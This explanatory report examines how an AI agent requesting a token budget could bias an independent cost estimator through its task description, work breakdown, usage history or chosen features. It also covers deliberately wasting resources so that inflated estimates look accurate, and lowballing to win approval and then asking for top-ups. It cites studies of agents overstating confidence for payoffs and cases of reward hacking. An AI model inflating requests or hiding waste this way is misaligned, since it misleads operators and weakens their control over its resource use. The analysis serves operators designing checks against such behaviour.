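# How an AI agent that requests resources can manipulate the inputs to an independent cost estimator

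## How a budget request is checked, and which inputs the requester supplies

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many rounds, calling tools such as a file editor or a test runner and reading what they return. In each round, the model's provider bills for tokens, the short chunks of text the model reads and writes, and the agent's actions may also use computing time, calendar time or money. An organisation that runs many agents has to decide how much each task may consume. One way is to let the agent request a budget and have an independent cost estimator predict how much the task should consume, so that the agent doesn't set the figure alone. The estimator may be a language model, a statistical formula or a person. This arrangement has the same weakness as much older forms of human budgeting, because the applicant usually knows the work best and the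 estimator learns about it largely from the applicant.

A coding agent might ask for 2 million tokens to fix a bug, which is an ordinary amount. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Usage ran into the millions of tokens, and the issue that used the most took about 7 million more than the one that used the least. Most of these tokens are input, because the agent carries its whole history into every new round. If it opens a file in round 3, the model processes that file again in rounds 4, 5 and 6.

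An agent requesting a budget describes the task, for example an intermittent fault in the date-handling code that may touch several modules. It attaches a plan that divides the work into five steps, from reproducing the fault to running the full test suite. The estimator looks up what the agent's earlier bug fixes consumed. It also extracts a few features, the measurable properties that its formula weighs, such as the number of files in the plan or the size of the codebase. It then calculates an estimate from all of these inputs. The operator adds a safety margin, since an honest run can use more resources than average, and grants either the resulting amount or the requested amount, whichever is smaller.

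In symbols, let c be the true cost of the task: what a competent agent working without waste would spend on it, on average over runs. The estimate is

ĉ = f(description, division, history, features)

where f stands for whatever the estimator does with its inputs. If m is the safety margin as a fraction of the estimate, the granted budget is

B = min(request, (1 + m)ĉ)

and the slack, the part of the grant that exceeds the true cost, is B − c.

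Suppose that fixing the bug takes 1.2 million tokens, that the estimator gets this exactly right, and that m is 0.25. The ceiling is then 1.5 million, so the agent receives that much of the 2 million it asked for, and the slack is 0.3 million. Now suppose that something in the agent's papers raises the estimate by a third, to 1.6 million, while the bug stays the same. The ceiling rises to 2 million, the agent receives everything it asked for, and the slack grows to 0.8 million, more than two and a half times as much.

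As long as the ceiling sets the grant, the slack splits into two terms:

B − c = mc + (1 + m)(ĉ − c)

The term mc is the allowance that every accurately estimated request receives. The rest is the estimate's error multiplied by the margin, so each 100,000 tokens of inflation add 125,000 tokens to the budget. A larger margin protects honest runs from running out of tokens, but it also increases the extra budget gained from each inflated token. The request caps the grant only weakly, because the agent writes the request too. To get more than the ceiling allows, the agent has to raise ĉ; asking for 3 million tokens would have gained it nothing while the ceiling was 1.5 million.

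Parts of this scheme already exist. *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes an operating-system resource controller that lets an agent declare, before a tool call, how much memory it expects to need. The declaration sets the limit for that call, with no separate estimate. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, the experimenter fixes the budget, and the services that the agent calls check its balance beforehand and record the cost afterwards. This is metering, which means counting resource use with equipment or software that the agent does not control, but the agent makes no budget request that could be checked.

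A closer case is *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), in which a trusted host program lays out a task as a fixed graph of subtasks that the agent cannot alter. The host gives each subtask a single token allowance. It calculates the allowance from a reference figure, fitted beforehand on attack-free runs and then frozen, and an advance count of the tokens that the subtask's first request may use. The assumed attacker is an outsider who plants bloated or misleading text in the tools and documents that the agent consults. The design was not meant to stop an agent that misstates its own needs, although the fixed graph would hamper one.

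### A separate estimator with the requester's inputs

An estimator is usually called independent if someone other than the applicant runs it and its method is not based on the applicant's, even if the applicant supplies the facts. Bai and colleagues argue for letting agents forecast their own usage partly because the executing agent has access to the codebase, tools and planning that drive the cost, while a separate predictor would have to rebuild that context from scratch. Rebuilding that context costs money. When they let agents inspect the code before forecasting, the forecast cost less than 6 percent as much as the task with GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task with two older Claude models. An operator who will not pay for a separate inspection has to rely on the agent's account.

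The United States buys weapons under the same constraint. Under the US Code section *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, the responsible official may not move a major weapons program into engineering development or production before considering an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost. The Pentagon's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation must conduct or approve that estimate. The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also calls for a comparison with an estimate by a group outside the organisation buying the system.

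Yet all the estimates, including independent ones, derive from one document, the technical baseline, which describes the program's technology, schedule and quantities. The program office generally writes it because, according to GAO, program offices know their own programs best. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University reference page, gives the same reason for having program staff write the Pentagon's version, the Cost Analysis Requirements Description (CARD). An earlier DoD manual, since superseded, also assigned the CARD to them.

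GAO takes one precaution, which is that the baseline should contain no cost data, so that separate teams can use it as a common basis for their own estimates. This excludes the program office's price but not its description of the work, which still carries a good deal of cost information. In GAO's list of typical contents, the statement of the system's purpose should give the estimator "a concept of its complexity and cost". The list also includes a work breakdown structure, which divides the program into elements to be priced, a description of older or similar systems, and measures of software size. These items correspond closely to the four inputs in f.

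GAO recommends comparing two estimates to find out whether other methods produce similar results. The comparison is a good test of the methods, but it cannot test the baseline, because both estimates use it. If the baseline overstates the amount of software by half, two excellent cost models will produce similar figures that are both too high.

The Pentagon's estimators can also check or reject the information they are given. DoD's *Cost Analysis Guidance and Procedures* (2024) requires the program office to deliver a draft Cost Analysis Requirements Description (CARD) at or before a kick-off meeting, held at least 180 days before the cost review board meets. The estimators then have 45 days to declare the draft insufficient, which can delay the whole decision. They may visit sites, ask for more contractor data, and obtain any record in the department that they consider necessary. The program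 manager and a senior executive must sign the final version. This six-month process is reasonable for a new missile but impractical for a request as small as a bug fix.

A case in GAO's guide illustrates how a poor or outdated description of a need can inflate a cost estimate. In 2006 the United States and Japan planned to move 17,600 Marines and dependents from Japan to Guam, and in 2012 they cut the number to 6,300. The Pentagon had not revalidated its public infrastructure requirements to match, and it had requested over $400 million for such projects since fiscal year 2012. Its $1.3 billion estimate for water and wastewater systems had no technical baseline. After GAO's review, the Pentagon redid its estimates and lowered both the estimate and its future budget requests. GAO does not suggest that anyone had padded the figure on purpose.

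### Estimate inflation and cost inflation

An obvious check is to compare the estimate with the actual cost afterward. GAO has agencies update their estimates with actual costs and explain the variances, and an operator of AI agents can do the same within the hour from metered usage. This check catches estimate inflation, a rise in the estimate with no rise in the true cost. It doesn't catch cost inflation, in which the agent's own choices raise what it actually spends and make a high estimate look correct.

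Let a be the actual spending and w the waste in it, so that, leaving chance aside, a = c + w. The comparison that the operator can make is

ĉ − a = (ĉ − c) − w

and the two inflations enter it with opposite signs. In the example the inflated estimate was 1.6 million and the true cost 1.2 million. If the agent works frugally and hands back the rest, the operator sees an overestimate of 0.4 million and can correct it. An agent that wastes 0.4 million makes the estimate look perfect. If it spends the entire grant of 2 million, the estimate looks too *low* by 0.4 million, and an estimator that learns from past spending will go higher next time, an effect that can build up over repeated budget periods.

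Better metering does not remove the difficulty, because a meter measures *a* but not *c*, which is counterfactual. In defence, the estimate even helps produce the spending that later confirms it. Under DoD's procedures, the estimators ask after the approval meeting for a certification that the service will fully fund the program, either to the independent estimate or to the service's own cost position.

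This kind of waste would be hard for a reviewer to spot. Bai and colleagues found that when the same agent attempted the same issue four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. An agent that spends 2 million tokens on a bug that needs 1.2 million falls well within that range. The more expensive runs also involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, with little or no gain in accuracy. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which draws on several studies of agent runs, also describes retry loops and agents that keep generating after they reach a passing solution. Those agents had no evident motive to overspend, so an agent that overspent deliberately could leave much the same trace. A reviewer also can't rely on how hard the bug looks, because experts' difficulty ratings track token use only loosely.

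Cost inflation does not require bad faith either. *RSIGym* shows the agent its remaining balance at any time. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) inserts a running tally into the agent's working text, with an instruction to make the best use of the available resources, so that the agent can adapt its strategy. An agent that follows this instruction may well run more checks on a grant of 2 million than on one of 1.2 million, and some of those checks may be worth having. In the repeated runs that Bai and colleagues compared, accuracy rose modestly from the lowest-cost run to the next and then levelled off. Even an observer who sees everything would therefore have some difficulty separating thoroughness from waste, and the definition of c depends on that distinction.

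### Which direction pays

The agent can also gain from a lower estimate if the operator approves tasks with low estimates more readily. Suppose estimates under 1 million tokens pass automatically and higher ones go to a human. If the documents the agent supplies bring the estimate for the same bug down to 0.8 million, the task starts at once with a budget of 1 million, which leaves a slack of minus 0.2 million because the fix needs 1.2 million. The agent runs out before finishing the fix and asks for more. The operator must then choose between granting a small top-up and losing the million tokens already spent, so the agent can get approval much more easily than it could have for the full amount at the start.

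It is sensible to allow second requests. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists negotiating for additional resources as one way an agent near the end of its budget should avoid failing abruptly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that an agent must estimate its own needs to decide well whether to request more. But a low bid helps the agent only if the second request succeeds. Chen and colleagues largely prevent this by giving each subtask one allowance that retries and replanning cannot renew, and by drawing any recovery from a finite shared pool.

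A low estimate is weak evidence that the requester meant to mislead. The Sentinel intercontinental missile overran a 2020 cost estimate by 81 percent, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*. The article gives no cause, and an overrun of that size could come from a low bid, a changed design or ignorance. In all twenty pairings of a model with a test environment, Lin and colleagues found that AI agents underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated them, and Bai and colleagues found that agents erred in the same direction on coding tasks. Neither experiment made approval of a task depend on a low figure, so the error looks more like optimism than strategy. An operator who scaled up every agent's figures to correct for this optimism would also increase figures that were already too high.

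### The four channels

A channel is a kind of input to the estimator that the requesting agent can influence, and each argument of f has one. The agent can word the task description to make the same bug appear larger or smaller. It also chooses how to divide the work, which determines how many pieces the estimator assesses and adds together. The estimator compares the new task with the agent's past usage, so earlier usage can raise or lower the current estimate. If the estimator gives weight to particular features, such as a file count, the agent can change them without changing what the fix requires.

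Some inputs are probably easier to manipulate than others. An agent can reword a paragraph with a few hundred tokens, but to raise a metered record of past usage, it must actually use more tokens on earlier jobs. The resources an agent needs to shift an input by a given amount matter as much as how far the estimate moves in response.

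## How accurately an agent's costs can be estimated when nobody interferes

Most defences against manipulation make the estimator ignore or discount some of the information available to it, which makes its estimates for honest requests worse. An operator can't work out how much accuracy a defence loses without knowing how accurate the estimates were before. The experiments that measured this baseline found large errors, which were presumably honest because the agents had no budget to gain from their forecasts.

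### Six designs

The simplest way to estimate an agent's costs is to ask the agent for a forecast. An independent estimator can use that forecast as one of several inputs, though the forecast itself isn't independent.

Another design gives the task description to a separate model. The model can state an estimate, or the operator can derive one from its internal state. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) does the latter. A small model processes a question, and a predictor uses its activations (the numbers it computes while processing) to forecast what a larger model's answer will cost. This method beat other external estimators in 69 of 72 comparisons, 50 of them by a statistically significant amount. But it forecasts the cost of answering a single question, and an agent's bill depends on dozens of later prompts that don't exist until the tools have returned their results.

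A regression fits a formula to finished tasks and applies it to measurable features of the new one. An average over similar past tasks is simpler. It needs only a spending record, but it gives every task of one kind the same figure. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared these designs on SWE-bench Verified issues with GPT-5.4 as the agent. Before the work began, the median of past runs missed by 179,000 tokens on average, the agent's own forecast by 152,000 and their regression by 144,000. Across the paper's 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the regression did slightly worse on average than the best rival in each pairing. None of the designs that work before the task starts is much more accurate than the others.

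In the remaining two designs, the estimator observes some of the work. A probe run is a short or cheap trial of the task; in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one such run raised the correlation between predicted and actual cost from 0.08 to 0.72. A forecast during execution starts with an estimate from any of the other designs and revises it as costs accumulate. It comes too late for the first grant but can inform a decision about a second.

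### Agents' forecasts of their own token use

Bai and colleagues tested models' forecasts of their own token use on the same eight models and 500 issues for which they had recorded actual use over four runs each. The agent kept all its tools, so it could read the code and run the existing tests, but it was told to return a token estimate instead of a fix. It had to split the job into stages and give separate figures for input and output tokens. The instructions included one worked example written by a person. Each model made three forecasts for every issue.

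The measure of accuracy was the Pearson correlation between forecast and actual use, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The best result was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens. All the models except Kimi K2, which reached 0.38 on input tokens, forecast their input less well than their output, and input makes up most of the cost.

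With a correlation of 0.39, even after the best possible straight-line correction of the forecasts, the typical error would be only 8 percent smaller than if the operator quoted the average for every issue (√(1 − 0.39²) ≈ 0.92). Random variation between runs can explain only part of the low correlation, because Bai and colleagues averaged each issue's usage over its four runs.

Correlation also doesn't measure bias. An agent that always forecast half of its actual usage would have a correlation of 1. All eight models underestimated their usage, most of all for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual usage reached the millions. The agents therefore underestimated the most expensive issues the most.

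Bai and colleagues removed the worked example to test whether its figure of about 1.27 million tokens for its own bug had anchored the forecasts. Most models then stopped following the instruction to estimate. The two that still complied, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated more severely than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. So some of the accuracy in the main results came from the example, which the operator supplies.

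More expensive forecasts were not better. The forecasts of two older Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, cost more than the task itself but did worse than those of Sonnet 4.5, which cost 32 percent as much as the task. GPT-5.2's forecasts were very cheap and still reached moderate correlations.

A person may not do much better from the issue text. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' ratings of how long each fix would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32. This measure compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Of the issues rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour, and 11.1 percent of the issues rated at over an hour took fewer than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes. The experts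 were estimating human time, so someone familiar with agents' token use might well do better, but the study did not test that.

The description also doesn't specify which model will do the work. On the same issues, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million tokens more than GPT-5, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on the 230 issues that all eight solved. A usage record or a fitted formula is therefore useful mainly for the model whose runs it is based on. The definition of true cost also needs to specify the model. If its "competent agent" were GPT-5, an honest request from Kimi K2 would look inflated by more than a million tokens.

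Issues that an agent fails to solve also tend to cost more, and the increase varies by model. On the 100 issues that every model failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million tokens more than on the issues that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. An estimator usually can't tell in advance which issues the agent will fail to solve.

### Opposite errors for tokens and for time

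The newest results, by contrast, show agents mostly overestimating the time they need. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three more recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research, then had them do the same tasks in fresh sessions with no time limit. Forecasts were too high 83 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 66 percent for its GPT-6 Astra and 63 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

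It's hard to say why the direction changed. The estimates were of minutes rather than tokens, the models were newer, the tasks were more varied, and the question was much barer than the staged questionnaire that Bai and colleagues used. Estimates also depend on which worker the question names. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5's estimates were about four times higher for a skilled human professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times higher. An operator who wants to correct for honest bias needs a separate factor for each model and each resource, and has to measure it again when either changes.

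Such a correction removes the bias but not the scatter. Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8, and they were about 3 times too high on average. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing every forecast by 3 would still leave them typically off by a factor of about 2.6, roughly the same as Fable's uncorrected forecasts. Some of that scatter comes from variation between runs of the same task, because each forecast was compared with only one run.

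### Why two runs of one task differ

The 30-fold gap between runs of the same issue is a maximum, while the factor of about 2 is an average. For each model and issue, Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by that of the cheapest, then averaged this ratio over the 500 issues.

The average gives a rough measure of ordinary noise. If the costs of repeated runs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest of four runs differ by about two standard deviations. A ratio of 2 between them then implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 1.4. Two thirds of runs would cost between 1/1.4 and 1.4 times the typical amount for their issue.

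If every issue had that much noise, a 30-fold gap would span ten standard deviations and almost never occur. The spread must therefore be far wider on some issues than on others. Bai and colleagues found that the issues with the highest average cost also varied most from run to run. A single safety margin for all tasks, like the fraction m in the budget formula, is then too large for routine work and too small for the hard cases.

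### Forecasts during a run

An estimator that waits until the work has begun can use the resource use measured so far. Lin and colleagues tested how well agents can do this for their own work. They let an agent finish a task without a budget and recorded the run. Then they replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because the forecasts came from replays, they did not add to the resource use being predicted.

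The test covered five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. Each worked in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), questions that take several searches to answer (Search-R1), software issues (SWE-bench), and a simulated warehouse with a budget of money, weeks and storage space.

The ranges usually missed the true remaining cost. On SWE-bench, the share that contained it ran from 6.5 percent for Qwen3 to 44.3 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant. The highest share anywhere was Gemini's 50.2 percent, on the warehouse task. At every stage of the run, most of the ranges that missed were too low, and weaker models gave more optimistic estimates than stronger ones.

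How well a model did the task was a poor guide to how well it forecast its own runs. Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly (75.8 percent), but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for Sonnet 4.6. This is mildly encouraging for using a different model as the estimator, although each model here forecast only its own runs.

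Seeing more of a run did not reliably improve the models' estimates. As the run went on, Gemini got much better at telling whether a Sokoban puzzle was still solvable, while Qwen3 got worse at judging whether SWE-bench tasks were. On runs that ended in failure, models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone. In the warehouse, scaling up the spending so far to the full length of the run often predicted money as accurately as the models did, though the models did better on storage space. A fitted predictor seems to use the same evidence better. On SWE-bench, the average error of the one that Ouyang and colleagues built fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 when it updated after each model call.

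Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast on Sokoban. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5 percent of the time before training and 47 percent of the time after it had learned from worked answers and then from trial and error. After training, the midpoints of its ranges had a median error of 28 percent. The 47 percent result applies only to Sokoban, although the paper's abstract presents it as the ceiling for training in general. Similar training reached 56.7 percent on Search-R1, 78.5 percent in the warehouse, and zero on SWE-bench, the environment closest to an ordinary bug fix. Forecasters trained in one environment and tested in another kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score.

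A model can also achieve high coverage simply by giving wide ranges. When the training examples used ranges equal to 10 percent of the tokens still needed, the model's ranges contained the true figure 26 percent of the time. With ranges 1,000 tokens wide, they contained it over 90 percent of the time, but each range spanned 40 percent of the puzzle's 2,500-token limit.

### How noise sets the margin and hides inflation

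For a budget only the upper end of the range matters, because the grant has to be high enough for most honest runs to finish. Let σ be the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise and ε that of the estimator's own error about the task, both in natural logarithms. If the two are independent, the gap between the estimate and the actual cost has a standard deviation of

s = √(σ² + ε²)

and, with errors on a bell curve, the margin that lets 90 percent of honest runs finish follows from

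1 + m = e^(1.28s)

Even a perfect estimator, with ε = 0, has to allow for σ. At the 0.34 derived from the repeated coding runs, m comes to about 0.55. The 25 percent margin in the earlier example would stop roughly one honest run in four before it finished. (This treats the average run and the median run as the same, which at this level of noise makes a difference of about 6 percent.)

The same s decides whether anyone notices an inflated estimate. After the task, the operator compares the estimate with the metered cost and flags the request if the estimate is too far above it. Suppose the operator accepts false alarms on 5 percent of honest requests. The estimate must then exceed the actual cost by a factor of e^(1.645s), which is 1.75 for the perfect estimator, before it triggers a flag. If something in the agent's papers raises the estimate by a factor g, the chance of a flag is

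Φ(ln g / s − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over n requests divides the noise by √n, so patience helps. The table applies this to the inflation by a third from the earlier example. It assumes estimate inflation alone, with no cost inflation to hide it.

| Estimator | Typical miss | Margin for 90% of honest runs | Chance of a flag on one request | Requests needed to catch it 80% of the time |
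|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, so only the runs vary | 1.3 times | 55% | 21% | about 9 |
| Good | 1.5 times | 90% | 14% | about 20 |
| As scattered as Fable 5.1's runtime forecasts | 2.6 times | 360% | 8% | about 110 |

The bottom row applies an error measured in minutes to tokens, so it is only a guide to scale. Still, large errors are normal in estimates made before a task starts. The regression by Ouyang and colleagues produced ranges meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes. On tasks that they ran repeatedly, these ranges were 752,500 tokens wide on average and contained 82 percent of outcomes. The agents' own ranges were less than half as wide and contained 53 percent.

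In the earlier example, the bug has a true cost of 1.2 million tokens and the agent asks for 2 million. With a perfect estimator and a 55 percent margin, the ceiling is 1.86 million, so an honest estimate gives the agent most of what it asked for. With the merely good estimator, the ceiling rises to about 2.3 million, and the agent gets its 2 million without manipulating anything. One drawback of inaccurate estimates for an operator is therefore that they give every requester slack, honest or not.

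Small inflations are the hardest to catch. Even with the perfect estimator, detecting a 10 percent rise would take about 80 requests, all from the same agent on comparable work. The operator must also know that agent's average honest error, because a steady bias doesn't shrink as requests accumulate. With nothing at stake, Fable 5.1's runtime forecasts averaged about 1.3 times the actual runtime, and GPT-6 Astra's about 1.4 times. If an estimator relied on such forecasts, a deliberate inflation of a third would be about the same size as these agents' honest error. The operator could separate the two only with a record of forecasts that the same model made when its budget didn't depend on them.

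## Whether AI agents would bias what the estimator sees

An operator can find that an agent's papers push estimates above the true cost without knowing why. The agent may have worked out that a higher estimate brings it more tokens. It may have picked up a habit in training that happens to raise estimates. Or it may misjudge the work. The estimate can be wrong by the same amount in each case, but the remedies differ. A penalty can deter deliberate inflation, a habit calls for different training, and a correction factor removes a consistent error.

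### Strategy, habit and error

An agent can deliberately bias the estimate only if it knows or guesses that an estimator reads its description and that a higher estimate means a larger budget. It could learn both from its instructions. Its motive could be benign, since a larger budget makes it more likely to finish its assigned task.

An agent can develop a habit of inflating estimates without any such knowledge. Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. Suppose some of its descriptions happen to contain phrasing that raises the estimate by a third, which in the earlier example raises the budget from 1.5 million tokens to 2 million. With ordinary variation between runs, about 74 percent of honest runs finish within the smaller budget and 93 percent within the larger one. If every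 finished run is rewarded, runs with the inflating phrasing are rewarded 19 percentage points more often, so training reinforces that phrasing.

A randomised experiment supports the premise that budgets affect success. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model 136 small program-repair tasks, four times each. The model solved 73.5 percent without a tight budget cap and 53.5 percent with one. The cap was severe: capped runs used about 600 tokens on average, compared with about 10,000 for uncapped runs.

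An agent can learn to phrase requests in ways that inflate estimates only if an estimator with similar weaknesses set its budgets during training, because such phrasing would gain it nothing extra if budgets were fixed. There is indirect evidence that a frontier model pursues scores by unintended means. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would take) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

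An agent's errors can look like dishonesty, and so can errors in reading its answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an auction in which bidding truthfully was the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 runs, while Llama 3.1 8B's did in only one. But Llama 3.1 8B's bids differed from its true value by 0.93 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.43. Over 30 runs, that average is less than one standard error from zero, so the bids look imprecise rather than biased. Scout also seemed less truthful at first, because the software that read its answers took the first number in each response instead of the last.

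An operator can separate the explanations by changing what the agent has to gain, or how it was trained:

| Change | Deliberate strategy | Trained habit | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the estimate won't affect its budget | Inflation shrinks | Inflation stays | Inflation stays |
| Make low estimates pay instead | Bias turns downward | Inflation stays | Inflation stays |
| Use a version of the model trained with fixed budgets | Inflation may stay | Inflation disappears | Inflation stays |

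Other cases would be harder to classify. Training could produce a habit that appears only when the instructions mention a budget, and the operator would mistake such an agent for a strategist until they tried the version trained with fixed budgets. An agent might also behave better in a test it recognises than in ordinary work.

Any change to the instructions also needs a control. Nabi and colleagues found that an agent solved 53.5 percent of tasks when its cap applied silently, 57.9 percent when it was told about the cap, and 60.7 percent when it was given an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. Compared with that placebo, telling the agent about its budget changed the success rate by −2.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A test for strategic inflation should likewise compare a sentence about the budget with an irrelevant one. Otherwise, researchers may mistake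 the effect of extra text for a response to incentives.

### Reports that affect what an agent receives

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a budget request. Six agents competed to supply material for each of 200 web-search queries, and the platform selected the two that reported the highest confidence in their material. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers held each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs.

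When selection earned no payoff, the new reports differed from the original ones by an average of 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no agent that had started below the selection cutoff crossed it. When selection earned a payoff, confidence rose by 0.218 relative to the no-payoff reports, and 95.8 percent of the agents that had started below the cutoff crossed it. The direction of the change distinguishes the effect of the incentive from ordinary noise more than its size does.

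Zhou and colleagues then added a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. The rise shrank to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of eligible agents still crossed. An agent that overstates its confidence by d loses ηd² in expected score, where η is the weight of the score, and gains b if the overstatement gets it selected. Lying therefore pays whenever

b > ηd²

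The paper sets both b and η to 1 for these queries, so that holds for any overstatement smaller than 1. Nearly half of the eligible agents therefore chose not to lie even though lying would have benefited them.

Some of that restraint may have been due to poor arithmetic. When agents could consult a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, 75.3 percent crossed under the same score. These agents also saw the competing reports, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. When a different payment rule cancelled the gain from selection, only 2.1 percent crossed. The reports followed the payoffs, as they would if the agents were deliberately strategic. But the instructions stated those payoffs, so the experiment shows agents pursuing a reward they had been told about, not seeking resources of their own accord.

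A cost estimate differs from this in several ways. The platform took each confidence report at face value, whereas an agent facing an independent estimator has to work out how its description or plan will move someone else's figure. The frozen material also left no room to reword a description or divide the work differently. And selection has a sharp cutoff, while a budget ceiling rises smoothly with the estimate. If each extra token is worth v to the agent and an inflation of d costs it ηd², its best choice is

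d = (1 + m)v / 2η

where m is again the safety margin. A heavier penalty makes the inflation smaller but never brings it to zero.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether AI agents report their preferences honestly under several sets of rules. In each run, five agents, such as job seekers, ranked five possible partners, such as companies. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played the agents. Each agent received its true preferences in writing, and its ranking counted as truthful only if it matched them. Every agent also knew the others' preferences, which makes strategic lying as easy as possible. The researchers ran each combination of model, rules, market and preferences 100 times.

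Under deferred acceptance, companies hold applications provisionally until the process ends, so a job seeker can't gain by misreporting their preferences. The models were truthful 95 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for people in an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues that used the same preferences. Under an adjusted version, in which lying can sometimes help the job seeker, the models were truthful 87 percent of the time and people about 70 percent.

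The Boston mechanism, once used to assign school places, makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant who ranks a popular partner first and is rejected may find the second choice already taken, so misreporting preferences can help. Agents reported truthfully much less often under this mechanism, and many that misreported got a partner they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest.

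Not every misreport was strategic. Under top trading cycles, in which participants exchange priorities with one another, an agent also cannot gain by lying, yet Gemini's truth-telling rates were centred between 70 and 90 percent. Under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance, misreports often left the agent worse off, and Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately. Truth-telling was also about four points lower when the market was presented as a job market than when it was presented as a school or nursery market, although the rules and preferences were the same.

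This experiment is further from cost estimation, because an agent that receives its true preferences in writing has nothing to estimate. An agent forecasting its token use is uncertain about the answer, so a deliberate exaggeration can look like an honest mistake. The comparison between rules still applies. These models were mostly honest under rules that rewarded honesty and much less honest under rules that didn't, and a budget ceiling that rises with the estimate rewards exaggeration.

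In their written reasoning, the agents sometimes named a mechanism or its best strategy even though the instructions did not. Their honesty may therefore come partly from recalling published theory. That would do little to keep a budget request honest, since an agent could just as easily recall advice on padding budgets.

Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a proportional-allocation game, in which each agent pays its bid and receives a share of a resource equal to its share of all bids. The agents make no statements that could be false, so the game doesn't test whether they would misreport. Agents based on Gemini Pro that were told to maximise their payoff for a single round settled at the Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own bid. For two agents that each value the whole resource at 2, this means each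 bids 0.5 and earns 0.5.

When the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and recommended using a lower bid as a signal, two agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. If both had bid 0.1, each would have earned 0.9. The game doesn't measure how often agents misreport, and the low bids were in large part due to the instructions. It also lacks the main temptation of a budget request, because an agent in the game loses money by bidding higher, whereas an agent requesting a budget loses almost nothing by writing a more alarming description.

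A second game in the same paper suggests another way to tell whether an agent is acting strategically. The agents chose production quantities over repeated rounds, and higher output by one reduced the price for both. They cooperated for most of the game, but one began to raise its output in round 9 and played purely for itself in the final round. An agent overspending on purpose to win larger budgets later should likewise stop once no later budget remains, while an agent overspending out of trained habit would probably continue.

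### Evidence against deliberate inflation

Current models mostly underestimate their token needs, and in one test agents never used a tool for requesting more budget. Some also leave available money unspent, so they would gain little by inflating their next budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) includes questions that require an expensive research step and cost about 322 units in total to answer. GPT-5.4 bought that step in none of 115 episodes with a budget of 202 units, one with 370 and three with 644.

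In the same benchmark, however, a Gemini model wasted more money when it had the largest budget. On 72 tasks where cheap evidence was enough, it bought the expensive research 1.4 percent of the time under the two smaller budgets and 19.4 percent of the time under the largest, although the task gave it no reason to make its costs look high.

Most of these tests gave agents nothing to gain by asking for more, so the low forecasts and unspent budgets mainly show that agents don't inflate their needs without a reason. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents a reason, nearly all the eligible ones overstated their confidence. An agent that asks for a working budget falls somewhere between these conditions because it benefits from a larger grant, but its instructions may not say so.

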